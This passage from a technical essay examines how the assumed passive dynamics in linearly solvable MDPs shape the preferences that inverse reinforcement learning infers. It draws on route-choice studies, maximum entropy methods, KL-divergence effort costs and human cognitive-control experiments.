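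Even for a machine, p may not describe what happens without intervention. Todorov describes a machine whose condition runs from 1 to 100, where higher is more broken. Without repair, it stays the same or gets up to eight steps worse with probability 0.9, and improves with probability 0.1. Each unit of repair costs 0.1. To treat this as an LMDP, he solves for a p that reproduces the repair costs. That p can't describe the unrepaired machine, because the KL divergence of the repaired dynamics from the unrepaired dynamics is not 0.1 per unit of repair.

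With random choice as the baseline, the two passive probabilities cancel, leaving the log odds of her choice, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This number reflects everything that influences her, including the climb back from the river, the traffic, the scenery and her routine. It is a fair summary of what she does, but it doesn't separate what she likes from what she finds easy.

Using habit as the baseline reverses the sign of the inferred preference. If she takes the main road 80% of the time on mornings when she is half asleep, her overall 60% means that, on balance, she departs from her habit in favour of the river. But habits usually grow out of earlier preferences. If she first chose the main road because it was faster, her habit already reflects that advantage, and an analyst who uses the habit as p removes it from the inferred costs. Experiments on people would be needed to find out whether overriding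 a habit has a cost anything like a KL divergence.

Of these readings of p, indifference is the one the model itself requires. If every state cost is zero, then v = 0 and z = 1 everywhere and the optimal dynamics π are exactly p, so whatever else p represents, it must be what the demonstrator would do if no place were better than any other. Using the rolling bicycle as p implies that an indifferent cyclist would let go of the handlebars, and using a coin toss implies that she would pick a branch at random. In the first-exit version, indifference means zero cost along the way and equal costs at the destinations, because if every step costs 1, she still has a reason to arrive sooner. Nobody has observed the commuter when she is indifferent, so the 0.3 is a guess about someone who doesn't care about time or scenery but finds it easier to turn towards the river, where she doesn't have to cross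 traffic.

Finally, if 60% of all cyclists at the fork take the main road, her inferred preference is zero under the population baseline. When the other cyclists also follow the model and share the same underlying passive dynamics, the inferred preference is her cost difference minus theirs. Anything they all dislike equally, such as an unlit stretch of the river path, cancels out. This would suit a company personalising route suggestions, but it would mislead a council deciding whether to install lights.

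### What p rules out

The passive dynamics also determine whether never taking an option counts as evidence about preferences. Suppose a motorway leaves from the same fork and the commuter never takes it. If p gives the motorway zero probability, its cost-to-go drops out of the equation, and avoiding it reveals no preference. If p gives it a probability of 0.01, the same behaviour implies that she finds the motorway infinitely worse than the other two branches, just as the gambler who always bought a ticket seemed to find walking away infinitely worse. Even with a finite record, maximum likelihood pushes the estimated cost-to-go up without limit unless the analyst constrains it.

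Which is right depends on why she stays off the motorway. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, argue that road connectivity belongs to the environment rather than to the reward, and that a legal prohibition is not necessarily a large negative preference. Their example is a traveller who bypasses a toll road. The cause could be the price, a school deadline, the lack of a car, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record or congestion, and a flexible reward function can represent all six as preferences. Setting p to zero for travellers without cars would account for the lack of a car before the fitting starts. For the cyclist, it would treat the ban on bicycles as a physical barrier, though she could ride past the sign and may be choosing to obey it.

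The opposite mistake is to rule out something the demonstrator does. As p(main) falls from 0.05 to 0.001, the commuter's inferred preference for the main road rises from 3.35 to 7.31 nats. At exactly zero the model breaks down, because even a single recorded trip on the main road has probability zero, whatever the costs. *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that spreads each traveller's trip over the network as a flow. That model may predict zero flow on a link that an observed route uses, which makes the likelihood zero. Baselines taken from records of habits or of other people are especially prone to this problem, since a turning that nobody happened to take gets probability zero.

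Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, show that leaving out available routes can distort estimates. They simulated travellers in a small network with 15 routes, where each unit of travel time changed a route's utility by −2.00. Assuming that only five routes were available, plus any other route a traveller was seen to take, gave an estimate of +3.35, which would mean that travellers preferred longer trips. With eight routes the estimate was +2.00. (The fitting algorithm did not converge in either case.) Twelve routes gave −2.06 and all 15 gave −2.15. They then simulated travellers who considered only 12 routes, and a model that allowed all 15 still came close, at −2.04.

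Including too many routes therefore did far less damage than including too few, but the three extra routes were so slow that hardly anyone would have taken them. A fast motorway closed to bicycles is a harder case, because an analyst who includes it has to explain why no cyclist uses the quickest road.

### Uniform over steps or over routes

Analysts often make p uniform because this seems to assume the least. A uniform p also links LMDPs to the maximum entropy method, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. That method has no explicit passive dynamics. When moves are deterministic, it gives each route a probability proportional to exp(−Σ c(x)), where c(x) is the cost of state x and the sum is over the states on the route, so routes with equal total costs are equally likely.

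In an LMDP, the probability of a route is proportional to its passive probability times exp(−Σ q(x)). Dvijotham and Todorov base the link on a comparison of these two expressions, but it needs a qualification, because "uniform" can mean equal weight on every route or equal weight on every exit at each step. Let d(x) be the number of exits from x. If p(x'|x) = 1/d(x), the passive probability of a route is the product of 1/d(x) along it, which is exp(−Σ ln d(x)). Routes through junctions with many exits start with less weight. The two methods therefore predict the same behaviour only if

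c(x) = q(x) + ln d(x).

The same result follows from the control cost. When p is uniform over the d(x) exits from x, KL(π‖p) = ln d(x) − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(x'|x) ln π(x'|x) is the entropy of the agent's choice. Penalising departures from a uniform p is therefore equivalent to rewarding entropy and adding a penalty of ln d(x) at each state.

Given the same behaviour, the two methods give the same cost-to-go, but their costs of being at x differ by ln d(x). If the maximum entropy method assigns the same cost to a junction with two exits and a junction with four, an LMDP with uniform steps makes the four-exit junction cheaper by ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 nats. If all junctions have the same number of exits, the difference is a fixed amount per step. Ziebart and colleagues' model of Pittsburgh has about 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, an average of three exits per segment.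 Switching to uniform steps would lower the cost of a three-exit segment by ln 3 = 1.10 nats without changing the predicted routes. They estimated a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per segment, in addition to the costs of distance and turns. How much of such a cost reflects the drivers' dislike of short roads depends on which convention is used.

When each state has its own free cost, the choice between uniform routes and uniform steps changes only the reported costs. Ziebart and colleagues instead built costs from features such as road type, speed and turns. If the number of exits is not one of the features, these costs cannot absorb ln d(x), so the choice also affects the model's predictions.

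Giving every route equal weight also corresponds to a passive walk, at least on a map without loops. At each junction, the walk takes each exit with a probability proportional to the number of routes beyond it. A commuter with no preferences would therefore tend to head towards the parts of town with the most routes through them.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turning. Their method gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses one step at a time gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. They consider this a defect, known as label bias, because routes with the same reward get different probabilities. An LMDP with uniform passive dynamics and zero state costs gives the same probabilities as the stepwise model. If travellers took each route a third of the time,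 an analyst using this LMDP would infer that the junction where the two routes split has a cost 0.69 nats lower than the corresponding point on the separate route.

In *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, the transport researchers Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020) use the same example to argue the opposite. They call equal thirds unrealistic and a split of 50%, 25% and 25% "more sensible", because the two overlapping routes are not really distinct alternatives. They are criticising recursive logit, which treats a journey as a sequence of choices between roads. Zimmermann and Frejinger note that this model is equivalent to the 2008 maximum entropy method.

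The evidence is mixed. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers and tested it on 7,403 trips. Its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the step-by-step model. The improvement was statistically significant, but it doesn't show which uniform baseline is better. Their step-by-step model values each turning by the single best route beyond it, whereas an LMDP averages over all the routes beyond it. To save time, they also compared only routes within a fixed class of reasonably good ones, so their weights were uniform only over that class.

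Knies and colleagues test the baselines against data by adding a penalty of κ ln d(x) at each junction, where d(x) is the number of exits. They interpret the penalty as an aversion to large sets of choices. With κ = 0 the model is ordinary recursive logit, and with κ = 1 its equations match an LMDP with uniform steps. At κ = 0, an extra exit makes a junction more valuable however bad the exit is, while at κ = 1 it does so only if it is better than the average of the existing exits. They fitted the model to GPS traces from a real road network and found support for a κ above zero. This counts against equal weight on routes, but it doesn't show that drivers dislike choosing, because a driver whose passive dynamics spread evenly over exits would produce the same penalty.

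In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) defends the maximum entropy side as a standard for how agents should choose. He treats entropy as the value of being able to choose for oneself, and assumes that adding an option never lowers the value of a decision. With d equally good exits, the value of being able to choose is ln d nats, the same amount that a KL cost with uniform steps subtracts.

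Dvijotham and Todorov consider the restriction to uniform passive dynamics particularly problematic for physical systems, which often have passive dynamics that a controller can exploit. For example, a pendulum about to fall left is more likely to move left than right.

### Copies and near-copies

Uniform baselines also depend on how the analyst divides the world into states. Suppose a more detailed map splits the river path into two lanes, and the commuter uses each on 20% of mornings. Her behaviour is unchanged, but a uniform p now gives one third each to the two lanes and the main road, raising the river's total from one half to two thirds. The inferred difference between either lane and the main road is ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 nats, up from 0.41. The increase is ln 2 again, because the river's passive weight relative to the main road has doubled. To recover 0.41, the analyst has to give 0.5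 to the main road and 0.25 to each lane, which requires noticing that the lanes are copies.

Choice theorists have known about this problem since 1960, when Gerard Debreu raised it against Duncan Luce's choice rule. Under Luce's axiom, which *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) recounts, the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available. Adding a near-duplicate of one option therefore takes probability from all the others, and Debreu thought it should not. Pitis shows that this kind of independence, together with the requirement that better options are chosen more often, leads to the exponential choice rule behind maximum entropy methods. He adds that the independence assumption is compelling for independent actions but fails for similar ones.

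Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people behave this way. Participants chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, each similar to the original and just as short. Under the standard model, the share going left should have fallen to 23%. It was 41%, closer to the 47.5% expected if the three routes on the right counted as a single option. The result differed significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%, though the sample was small.

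The effect on inferred costs is large. An analyst who gives all four routes equal passive weight would conclude from the 41% that the left route is better than the average right-hand route by ln(0.41/0.197) = 0.73 nats, whereas the two-route trial suggests a slight preference of 0.10 nats for the right.

Bobu and colleagues' alternative, LESS, divides the weight of each route by the density of similar routes around it. In terms of passive dynamics, it replaces a uniform distribution over routes with one that gives less weight to routes in crowded areas. They found that inferences under the standard model are too weak when a demonstration has many similar alternatives and too strong when it has few. But in simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each model, each model was the better one for inferring preferences from behaviour it had generated, so LESS is an improvement only to the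 extent that people choose as it assumes. When 12 people guided a robot arm, LESS gave more consistent inferences from single demonstrations in one task when the analyst compared each demonstration with at most 100 sampled alternatives. The advantage disappeared with 300 or more, and LESS was less consistent than the standard model when Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations.

In route choice, similar options usually overlap, and transport researchers have a standard correction for this called path size, which is still used, for instance in *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026). To calculate a route's path size, each road's share of the route's length is divided by the number of available routes that use that road, and the results are added up. The model multiplies the route's weight by its path size, which therefore acts as a passive weight on whole routes.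 Suppose the three equally good routes from A to B are equally long, and two of them share 90% of their length. Those two each have a path size of 0.9/2 + 0.1 = 0.55, and the separate route has a path size of 1. The predicted probabilities are 26%, 26% and 48%. If the two routes share only 10%, the probabilities are 33%, 33% and 34%. Path size thus moves the prediction between the two answers for this example depending on how much the routes overlap, which neither uniform baseline can do.

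The correction needs a list of routes, and step-by-step models exist partly to avoid making one. A version for recursive logit measures overlap by the expected traffic on each link. According to *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025), this adds substantial complexity, because the analyst must fix the utility parameters beforehand and recalculate the measure for every pair of origin and destination. Nested recursive logit instead allows the unobserved influences on similar routes to be correlated. Zimmermann and Frejinger report that estimating it on one set of bicycle data took 336 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary recursive logit. *A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021) works with flows over the whole network, so the road layout determines which routes compete most closely.

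Shared roads are only one source of similarity. Tran and colleagues distinguish them from a traveller's lasting tastes, which link repeated trips, and from congestion, which links different people's choices. They warn that a neural network can improve predictions without showing which of these sources is present.

*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* proposes a way to detect redundant options automatically in AI models that choose from a list, by comparing the model's internal representations of the options. The method removes the effect of copies exactly when their representations are identical. For near-copies, the analyst still depends on a measure of similarity, as with the features in LESS or the road lengths in path size, and the demonstrator may use a different one. Bobu and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a feature the analyst left out makes every option distinct to the person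 choosing. That person would behave much as the standard model predicts, so correcting for similarity could make the inference worse.

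## The KL divergence as a price: physical effort, mental effort and the evidence from people

In an LMDP, the control cost of raising an outcome's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 is 0.64 nats, and the control cost of raising it from 0.01 to 0.99 is 4.50 nats. The table gives more control costs, in nats, for an outcome that either happens or doesn't. As before, the control cost of making the outcome certain is −ln p.

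| Passive probability | Raised to 0.5 | Raised to 0.9 | Raised to 0.99 | Made certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.61 |

A person with KL control costs would have some odd traits. They would act on every preference at least a little, however small the benefit, because tiny adjustments cost almost nothing. Moving an even chance to 51%, for example, costs 0.0002 nats. Becoming unpredictable can also cost more than becoming predictable. Moving a default probability of 99% to 50% costs 1.61 nats, two and a half times the cost of moving a default of 50% to 99%.

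Researchers justify the KL cost as either the physical effort of acting on a system that also moves at random or the mental effort of overriding a default policy.

### Pushing against noise

For a moving object, the KL divergence becomes a familiar measure of effort. If nobody pushes a trolley, its velocity changes over a short time h by some average amount plus Gaussian noise with variance hσ². A push u adds hu to the average change and doesn't affect the noise. At the end of the step, the passive and controlled velocities therefore have Gaussian distributions with the same variance and with means m₀ and m₁ = m₀ + hu.

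At a given velocity y, the logarithm of the ratio of the controlled curve to the passive one is

[(y − m₀)² − (y − m₁)²] / (2hσ²).

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the controlled curve. There, (y − m₁)² averages hσ² and (y − m₀)² averages hσ² + (hu)². The difference is (hu)², so

KL = (hu)² / (2hσ²) = h · u²/(2σ²),

which is a cost of u²/(2σ²) per unit of time.

Control engineers often use a cost that grows with the square of the push. The KL cost also divides by σ², which is unusual. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) points out that more noise therefore lowers the control cost. In Todorov's car-parking problem the noise has scale 1, and holding the car still on the steepest part of the hill takes an acceleration of 7.6. The control cost is 28.6 nats per unit of time, compared with 5 for the time itself. If the noise were twice as large,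 the control cost of the same hold would fall to 7.1, because the push would stand out less from the noise.

Noise and control also have to act through the same channel. In the car problem, both change the speed, and neither changes the position directly. If the driver could push in a direction that had no noise, the passive curve in that direction would have zero width, so any push would fall outside its support and have infinite cost. If noise acted where the driver could not, the LMDP would treat it as something the driver could influence, like the weather in the earlier example. Todorov derives a general condition for several directions, under which control must have a lower cost in directions with more noise. When the noise is twice as large sideways as forwards, a sideways push must have a quarter of the cost of a forward push of the same size.

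The derivation above requires noise of the same size whatever the command, but people's force varies more the harder they push. Over a wide range, its standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to the force. If an analyst measured the noise at each level of effort and put σ = ku into the formula, u would cancel, leaving a cost of 1/(2k²). With noise at a tenth of the force (k = 0.1), the cost would be 50 nats per unit of time, whether the person is lifting a cup or a suitcase.

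Letting the width of the controlled curve vary doesn't fix the formula. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise in a step adds 0.81 nats even if the average stays the same, and halving it adds 0.32. These amounts do not shrink as the steps get shorter. With 20 steps per unit of time, as in Todorov's simulation of the car, doubling the noise would add 16 nats per unit of time, and in continuous time the divergence would be infinite. Under this formula, someone whose muscles become noisier with effort could therefore never push at all. For the same reason, when the steps are very short, an LMDP agent shifts only the average, even though it may choose any distribution.

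Strangely, the formula also implies that when a pianist halves the noise in her fingers by practising, each movement becomes four times as costly. An analyst can offset this by lowering λ, the factor that multiplies the control cost, but that also lowers the cost of movements the pianist never practised. For people, then, u²/(2σ²) is at best an ordinary quadratic effort cost, and its link to noise comes from the mathematics rather than from how muscles work.

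### The cost of overriding a default

In psychology, p is the default policy, and the KL divergence is the amount of information a person must process to do something else. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) calls the default a habit prior, meaning what the person would tend to do without deliberating. The best policy reweights these habits as it does in the LMDP.

*Efficient numerosity estimation under limited time*, also from 2025, extends the idea from movement to people estimating a number of items. Before looking, the observer has a default distribution of guesses, and shifting it uses resources in proportion to the KL divergence. Suppose the default guesses form a bell curve around 10 and there are really 20 items. If the loss is the squared error, the average guess is a weighted average of 10 and 20. With equal weights it is 15, and if a shorter look leaves fewer resources,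 it moves towards 10.

If the KL divergence measures mental work, it should also affect how long people take to act. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this prediction explicitly. In its simulations of two grid games, weighting the information cost more heavily made decisions faster overall, but decisions remained slow in states that required precise control. The simulations calculated reaction times from the information cost itself, so they don't test whether people behave this way.

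### Planning, habits and the Stroop task

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, propose a different reason for the KL cost, which is that it makes planning easier for the brain. An exact planner has to work out the best choice at every future step before it can judge the current one. An LMDP agent can instead store a map of how its default policy moves through the world and reuse that map whenever its goals change. The control cost is then the difference between the exact problem and an easier one, and Piray and Daw state that it does not represent a physical resource that runs out.

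If overriding a default is unpleasant, the control cost is part of what the person wants to avoid, and reducing it makes them better off. If the control cost is instead a side effect of a mental shortcut, the person makes mistakes that tend to follow the default, but departing from it isn't unpleasant. Both interpretations predict the same choices and lead to the same inferred state costs, so an analyst can't tell from choices alone which is right.

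All of Piray and Daw's results about behaviour are simulations. They set λ to 1 in nearly all of them, chose the default probabilities by hand, and plotted published data alongside the output without fitting the model to the data. The planning simulations used a uniform default. In a decision tree seven levels deep, with random costs at each state, the model came close to the lowest possible average cost. It also reproduced a classic result in which rats avoided a part of a maze where they had received shocks, although they had not walked there since. These simulations show that a KL agent can plan about as flexibly as animals do, but an exact planner can do this too.

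Piray and Daw's account of mental control uses a non-uniform default. In the Stroop task, people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the ink colour. Reading the word is easier, so they gave naming the ink a default probability of 0.2. Always naming the ink then has a control cost of −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats, compared with 0.22 for always reading the word. With their reward of 2 for a correct answer and nothing for an error, the formula gives 65% correct answers, and reaching 95% would take a reward of 4.33. In published data from 20 people, promising money for correct answers reduced errors, and higher reward also reduces errors in the model. The direction of this effect supports a trade-off between reward and control, but almost any control cost would produce the same direction.

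Another simulation concerns rats that have learned to associate a signal with a particular food. Once the signal comes on, they favour the lever that delivers that food, even if they are full. In the simulation, the signal raises the default probability of the matching food from 0.33 to 0.5. The foods are equal in value to one another whether the rat is hungry or full, so the model chooses each food with its default probability. Any cost that is zero at the default would give the same result, so this simulation tests the idea of a default but not the KL formula.

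More direct evidence for a stable default comes from recordings of grid cells, which fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves through space. Rats that had learned to run back and forth in an open box, as though it had internal walls, kept nearly the same grid patterns as when they ran freely. Real walls changed the patterns. Piray and Daw interpret this as evidence that the brain stores a map based on the default policy rather than on the rat's current behavior. The recordings don't measure the control cost of departing from that policy.

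The theory also makes a testable prediction about how people treat gambles. Like the lottery player from earlier, Piray and Daw's agent overrates them. It values an even chance of winning or losing 10 at 9.3, although the average outcome is zero. It therefore chooses a path that leads to the gamble over one that is better on average. Piray and Daw predicted that people would either make the same mistake or take longer to plan, but they knew of no experiment that had tested this.

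### Five laps and forty trials

Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023), in *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, applied a KL cost to recorded human behaviour. Their data came from an experiment published in 2019, in which people explored a virtual maze with 12 landmarks and 6 intersections. Red arrows first led each participant along the same route five times. The participant then completed 40 trials, each from one landmark to another. The experimenters let one group take any route and told the other to take shortcuts.

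Lancia and colleagues divided the maze into 66 places. Their default policy follows the arrows along the trained route and picks each move with equal probability everywhere else. They call the KL divergence from this default "control information" and add it up along the path. Going north adds nothing if the default is to go north, and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats if the default picks one of four directions at random. For each amount of control information, they calculated the shortest route an ideal planner could find.

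The shortcut group used 0.52 more control information per step than the free group (p = 0.017). In the free group, control information per step rose by 0.06 for each unit of route length that the best route saved over the trained one (p = 0.01). In the shortcut group it rose by 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. About a third of participants in the free group and a quarter in the shortcut group came very close to the ideal planner's trade-off. The shortcut group took shorter routes, but was less likely to get the best route possible with the control information it used.

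Most people varied a lot from one trial to the next, and very few in the free group always kept to the trained route. Variability was greater in the free group than in the shortcut group. Some of this variability fits the theory, because a shortcut saves more on some trials than on others. Lancia and colleagues also suggest that motivation fluctuates and that people remember some parts of the maze better than others. An analyst who assumes a single λ per person would mistake a day of low motivation for a weaker wish to arrive quickly.

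The experiment supports a trade-off between route length and keeping to a familiar path, but it doesn't test the KL formula. Each trial produced one path, and at most places on a path the participant made only one move. The estimated policy there gives that move a probability of 1, so the KL divergence is −ln of the move's default probability. Control information is therefore close to a weighted count, in which each move against the arrows adds a fixed amount and each move in unfamiliar territory adds a smaller amount. Any theory that penalizes leaving the route would rank the paths in much the same way.

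The size of the larger cost is also arbitrary. If the default followed the arrows with certainty, the cost of leaving the route would be infinite. To keep it finite, the default must give other moves some small probability, and the cost is 4.6 nats if that probability is 0.01 and 6.9 nats if it is 0.001. A person who follows the trained route backwards incurs this cost at nearly every step. Lancia and colleagues concede that such a high cost isn't necessarily plausible.

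They did look for signs of thinking that don't depend on the route taken. People stopped and looked around more often at places where the right move depends heavily on the goal, with a correlation of 0.61. But a simple measure of how many shortest paths pass through a place correlated with these stops just as well, at 0.64. People took an average of 1.95 seconds before setting off, and this time did not correlate with information cost. This counts against the simplest version of the reaction-time prediction, although people may have planned along the way.

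### Four assumptions about effort

The mental-effort interpretation assumes that effort comes from departing from a default. One objection is that plenty of default behaviour is exhausting, while some departures are easy. An accountant doing a familiar but difficult tax return incurs no KL cost, but she does incur one if she takes an unusual route to the coffee machine. *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (2026) separates the resources that a difficult task recruits automatically from a person's voluntary decision to engage with it. The KL cost has more to do with voluntary control. A defender of the interpretation can put the difficulty of the tax return into the state cost q, so that the KL term covers only the overriding of defaults. But q then measures how tired the work makes the accountant as well as what she wants.

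KL control costs also add up over steps, because the divergence between two distributions over whole paths exactly equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Suppose a walker's usual route has ten corners, and at each one the default gives the other turning a probability of 0.1. Always taking the other turning adds 2.30 nats per corner, or 23.0 in total. That may be too high for someone who planned the new route before leaving home, since they made one decision and are now carrying it out. The model can allow for this by including the plan in the state. Once the walker has adopted the new route, the default is to follow it, and the remaining corners add almost nothing. The maze results suggest that people plan both in advance and along the way. Lancia and colleagues conclude that planning continued during the journey, but participants who found the shortest path stopped to look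 around less, as if they had worked it out in advance.

A third assumption is that acting randomly has no KL cost when the default is random, so a KL agent with an even default and no preferences would choose its actions at random. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, a 2025 experiment with many possible actions and various response deadlines, gives mixed evidence. It measures how strongly people's choices depended on the situation, which is the average KL divergence from their own overall mix of actions. Most participants earned close to the highest reward possible for that amount of information. But 13 used six or seven different actions largely regardless of the situation, and earned less than they would have by always choosing a safe action. Always choosing the safe action would have required no information, so the cost of information can't explain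 their behaviour. Defenders can say that these people were confused or had stopped trying, and removing them did not change the experiment's main conclusions. An analyst studying a single demonstrator has no other participants to compare them with.

Finally, the LMDP assumes one fixed default, although habits change with practice. Suppose the commuter from earlier starts with an even default and takes the main road on 60% of mornings, which implies a preference of 0.41 nats. If her behaviour in each round becomes her default for the next and her preference stays the same, she will take the main road 69% of the time in the second round, 77% in the third and 98% in the tenth. An analyst who still assumes an even default would then infer a preference of 4.05 nats, ten times the true value. Piray and Daw reply that defaults change slowly. In their simulation of habit learning, each step moves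 the default by about 1%, so it is nearly constant over a short record. They also use this slow change to explain why habits persist after a goal has moved. But a demonstrator whose behaviour has been stable for years could have any of a wide range of preferences, depending on how much of that behaviour comes from the default.

### Other prices for the same departure

One might hope that the mathematics singles out the KL divergence, since it makes the Bellman equation linear. It doesn't. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* gets linear equations from a whole family of costs called Rényi divergences. A number θ picks out one member of the family, and the KL cost is the case θ = 0. The agent's attitude to risk changes along with the cost. With θ above zero it gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and with θ below zero to good ones. Except at θ = 1, the cost-to-go satisfies

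v(x) = q(x) − ln E[exp(−(1 − θ) v(x'))] / (1 − θ),

where the expectation is over the passive dynamics. At θ = 1 it is simply q(x) plus the expected cost-to-go under the passive dynamics.

For every θ, the optimal choice rule is to multiply p by exp(−v) and rescale. The walker at the first junction, with costs of 1.39 for the park and 0 for the shop, therefore goes to each half the time. Only the junction's cost-to-go changes with θ, from 0.69 for θ = −1 to 0.92 for the KL cost and 1.11 for θ = 1.

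So in the inverse problem, if each state's cost is a free parameter, no amount of behaviour in one environment can distinguish between these divergences. Whichever divergence the analyst assumes, the choices give the same v, and only q differs. If earlier choices put the junction's cost-to-go at 0.92, an analyst who assumes KL gives the junction a state cost of zero, while one who assumes θ = 1 gives it −0.19 and fits the data equally well. To find out which divergence describes a person's control cost, an experimenter has to know some of the rewards, or change the environment and see which set of costs still predicts the behaviour.

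In economists' experiments with known rewards, people did not respond as a KL cost predicts. Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, used data from a 2023 experiment by Dean and Neligh in which participants earned a reward for correctly identifying the state they were in, and could acquire more information to improve their accuracy. As the reward grew, accuracy rose less than predicted by the standard model, whose cost is a KL divergence from the person's own average choices. Ui used a family of costs with a parameter α, where α = −1 gives the KL cost. The estimate of α from individual choices was about 3, allowing each person a different overall cost of information.

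The two costs lead to very different predictions. Suppose two states are equally likely and a reward is just big enough to bring accuracy to 75%. Doubling the reward would raise accuracy to 90% under the KL cost, but only to 82% with α = 3, where reaching 90% would take nearly seven times the original reward. Preferences inferred from choices differ in the same way. If someone with an even default picks one option 90% of the time, the KL cost implies a preference of 2.20 units, while α = 3 implies 12.3. At 99%, the figures are 4.60 and about 1,250. If α = 3 describes people better, an LMDP would greatly underestimate the preferences behind frequent choices.

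Ui's result may not carry over directly to LMDPs. His participants were working out what was true rather than overriding a habit, and his model has no fixed default, because the reference distribution adjusts to the person's choices. The value of α could be quite different for someone leaving a familiar route. Theory also offers little guidance on what α should be. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) extends the KL cost to a still broader family and gives mathematical convenience as the reason for choosing that family.

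Some of the alternatives also remove the hard limit that p places on behaviour. In one of Ui's examples, with α = 3, the reference distribution puts all its probability on an option worth 0. In a state where another option is worth 2, the person still chooses the better option half the time, whereas a KL agent would never choose it.

In *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025) object to the KL cost partly on these grounds and partly because it ignores how close two actions are. They looked at an existing experiment in which groups of four people decided, over 20 rounds, how many of 40 tokens to give to a shared pot. Suppose a player gives 20 tokens with a default probability of 0.9, and every other amount is equally likely. The KL cost of switching to 21 tokens for certain is 6.0 nats, the same as for switching to 40. Evans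 and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. By that measure, the switch to 21 is about 2 and the switch to 40 is 20.

They found that contributions mostly changed by small amounts, upwards about as often as downwards, which suggests that players stayed near their earlier choices. The comparison of distance measures is weaker evidence. Evans and colleagues took a player's policy to be the average of everything the player had done so far, and such an average moves less as the rounds go by. After the eighth round, one contribution can shift the mean by fewer than 5 tokens, whatever the player does. They also did not test which cost best predicts the next choice.

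A good reply to the objection about closeness is that p can describe which actions are close. If the default is a bell curve around 20 tokens with a standard deviation of 3, the derivation for the trolley applies. Shifting the curve by one token gives a KL divergence of 0.06 nats, and shifting it by ten gives 5.6. But p then has to represent both how often the player does something by default and how hard it is to do, and these can differ. The players in this experiment favoured round numbers such as 5 and 10. Someone with that habit rarely gives 11 tokens, so the KL cost of giving 11 is high, even though it is hardly more difficult than giving 10.

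## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about the passive dynamics

The commuter's choices implied anything from a preference of 3.35 nats for the main road to one of 0.98 nats against it, depending on the passive dynamics p. More mornings of data would not have narrowed that range. Dvijotham and Todorov's claim that behaviour determines the costs uniquely assumes that p is known. Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada (2017), in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP*, proved that the costs are not unique when p is unknown. For example, if every cost is zero and p equals the observed behaviour π, the agent has no reason to exert control, so the model reproduces π exactly. This solution fits any behaviour, and it describes a demonstrator who has no preferences and only follows the passive dynamics.

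Unknown dynamics are less of a problem in some other models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) estimates rewards together with the effects of actions. In that setting, each recorded action and its outcome provide direct evidence about the dynamics. In an LMDP, p describes what the demonstrator would have done without control, but the record contains only what she did. Behaviour still reveals more about p than the theorem might suggest.

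### Trading drift for preference

The zero-cost solution belongs to a large family. Take any state reweighting m, which attaches a positive factor m(x') to each next state, and replace p and the desirability z by

p_m(x'|x) = p(x'|x) m(x') / E_p[m(x')|x] and z_m(x') = z(x') / m(x').

The optimal dynamics are proportional to passive probability times desirability. The factor m(x') cancels in the product of p_m and z_m, leaving the original product divided by E_p[m(x')|x]. This denominator is the same for every next state, so normalising the products to sum to 1 removes it, and the predicted behaviour π stays the same.

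There are no other alternatives. If two pairs of passive dynamics and desirabilities both predict π, dividing one formula for π by the other shows that the two passive dynamics differ by the ratio of the desirabilities, m, times a factor that depends only on x. That factor must be 1/E_p[m(x')|x], because probabilities sum to 1.

The reweighting raises the cost-to-go of each state by ln m. Terminal costs rise by the same amount, and the costs of the other states become

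q_m(x) = q(x) + ln m(x) − ln E_p[m(x')|x].

Choosing m = z gives the zero-cost solution. Choosing m = z² turns every cost-to-go v into −v, which reverses the demonstrator's preferences. The walker from the first example went to the park and the shop equally often, which with p(park) = 0.8 meant that she preferred the shop by 1.39 nats. Here z² is 0.0625 for the park and 1 for the shop, so the new passive probability of the park is 0.8 × 0.0625/(0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.2, and she now prefers the park by 1.39 nats. Her behaviour alone can't show whether she drifts towards the park and prefers the shop, or the reverse.

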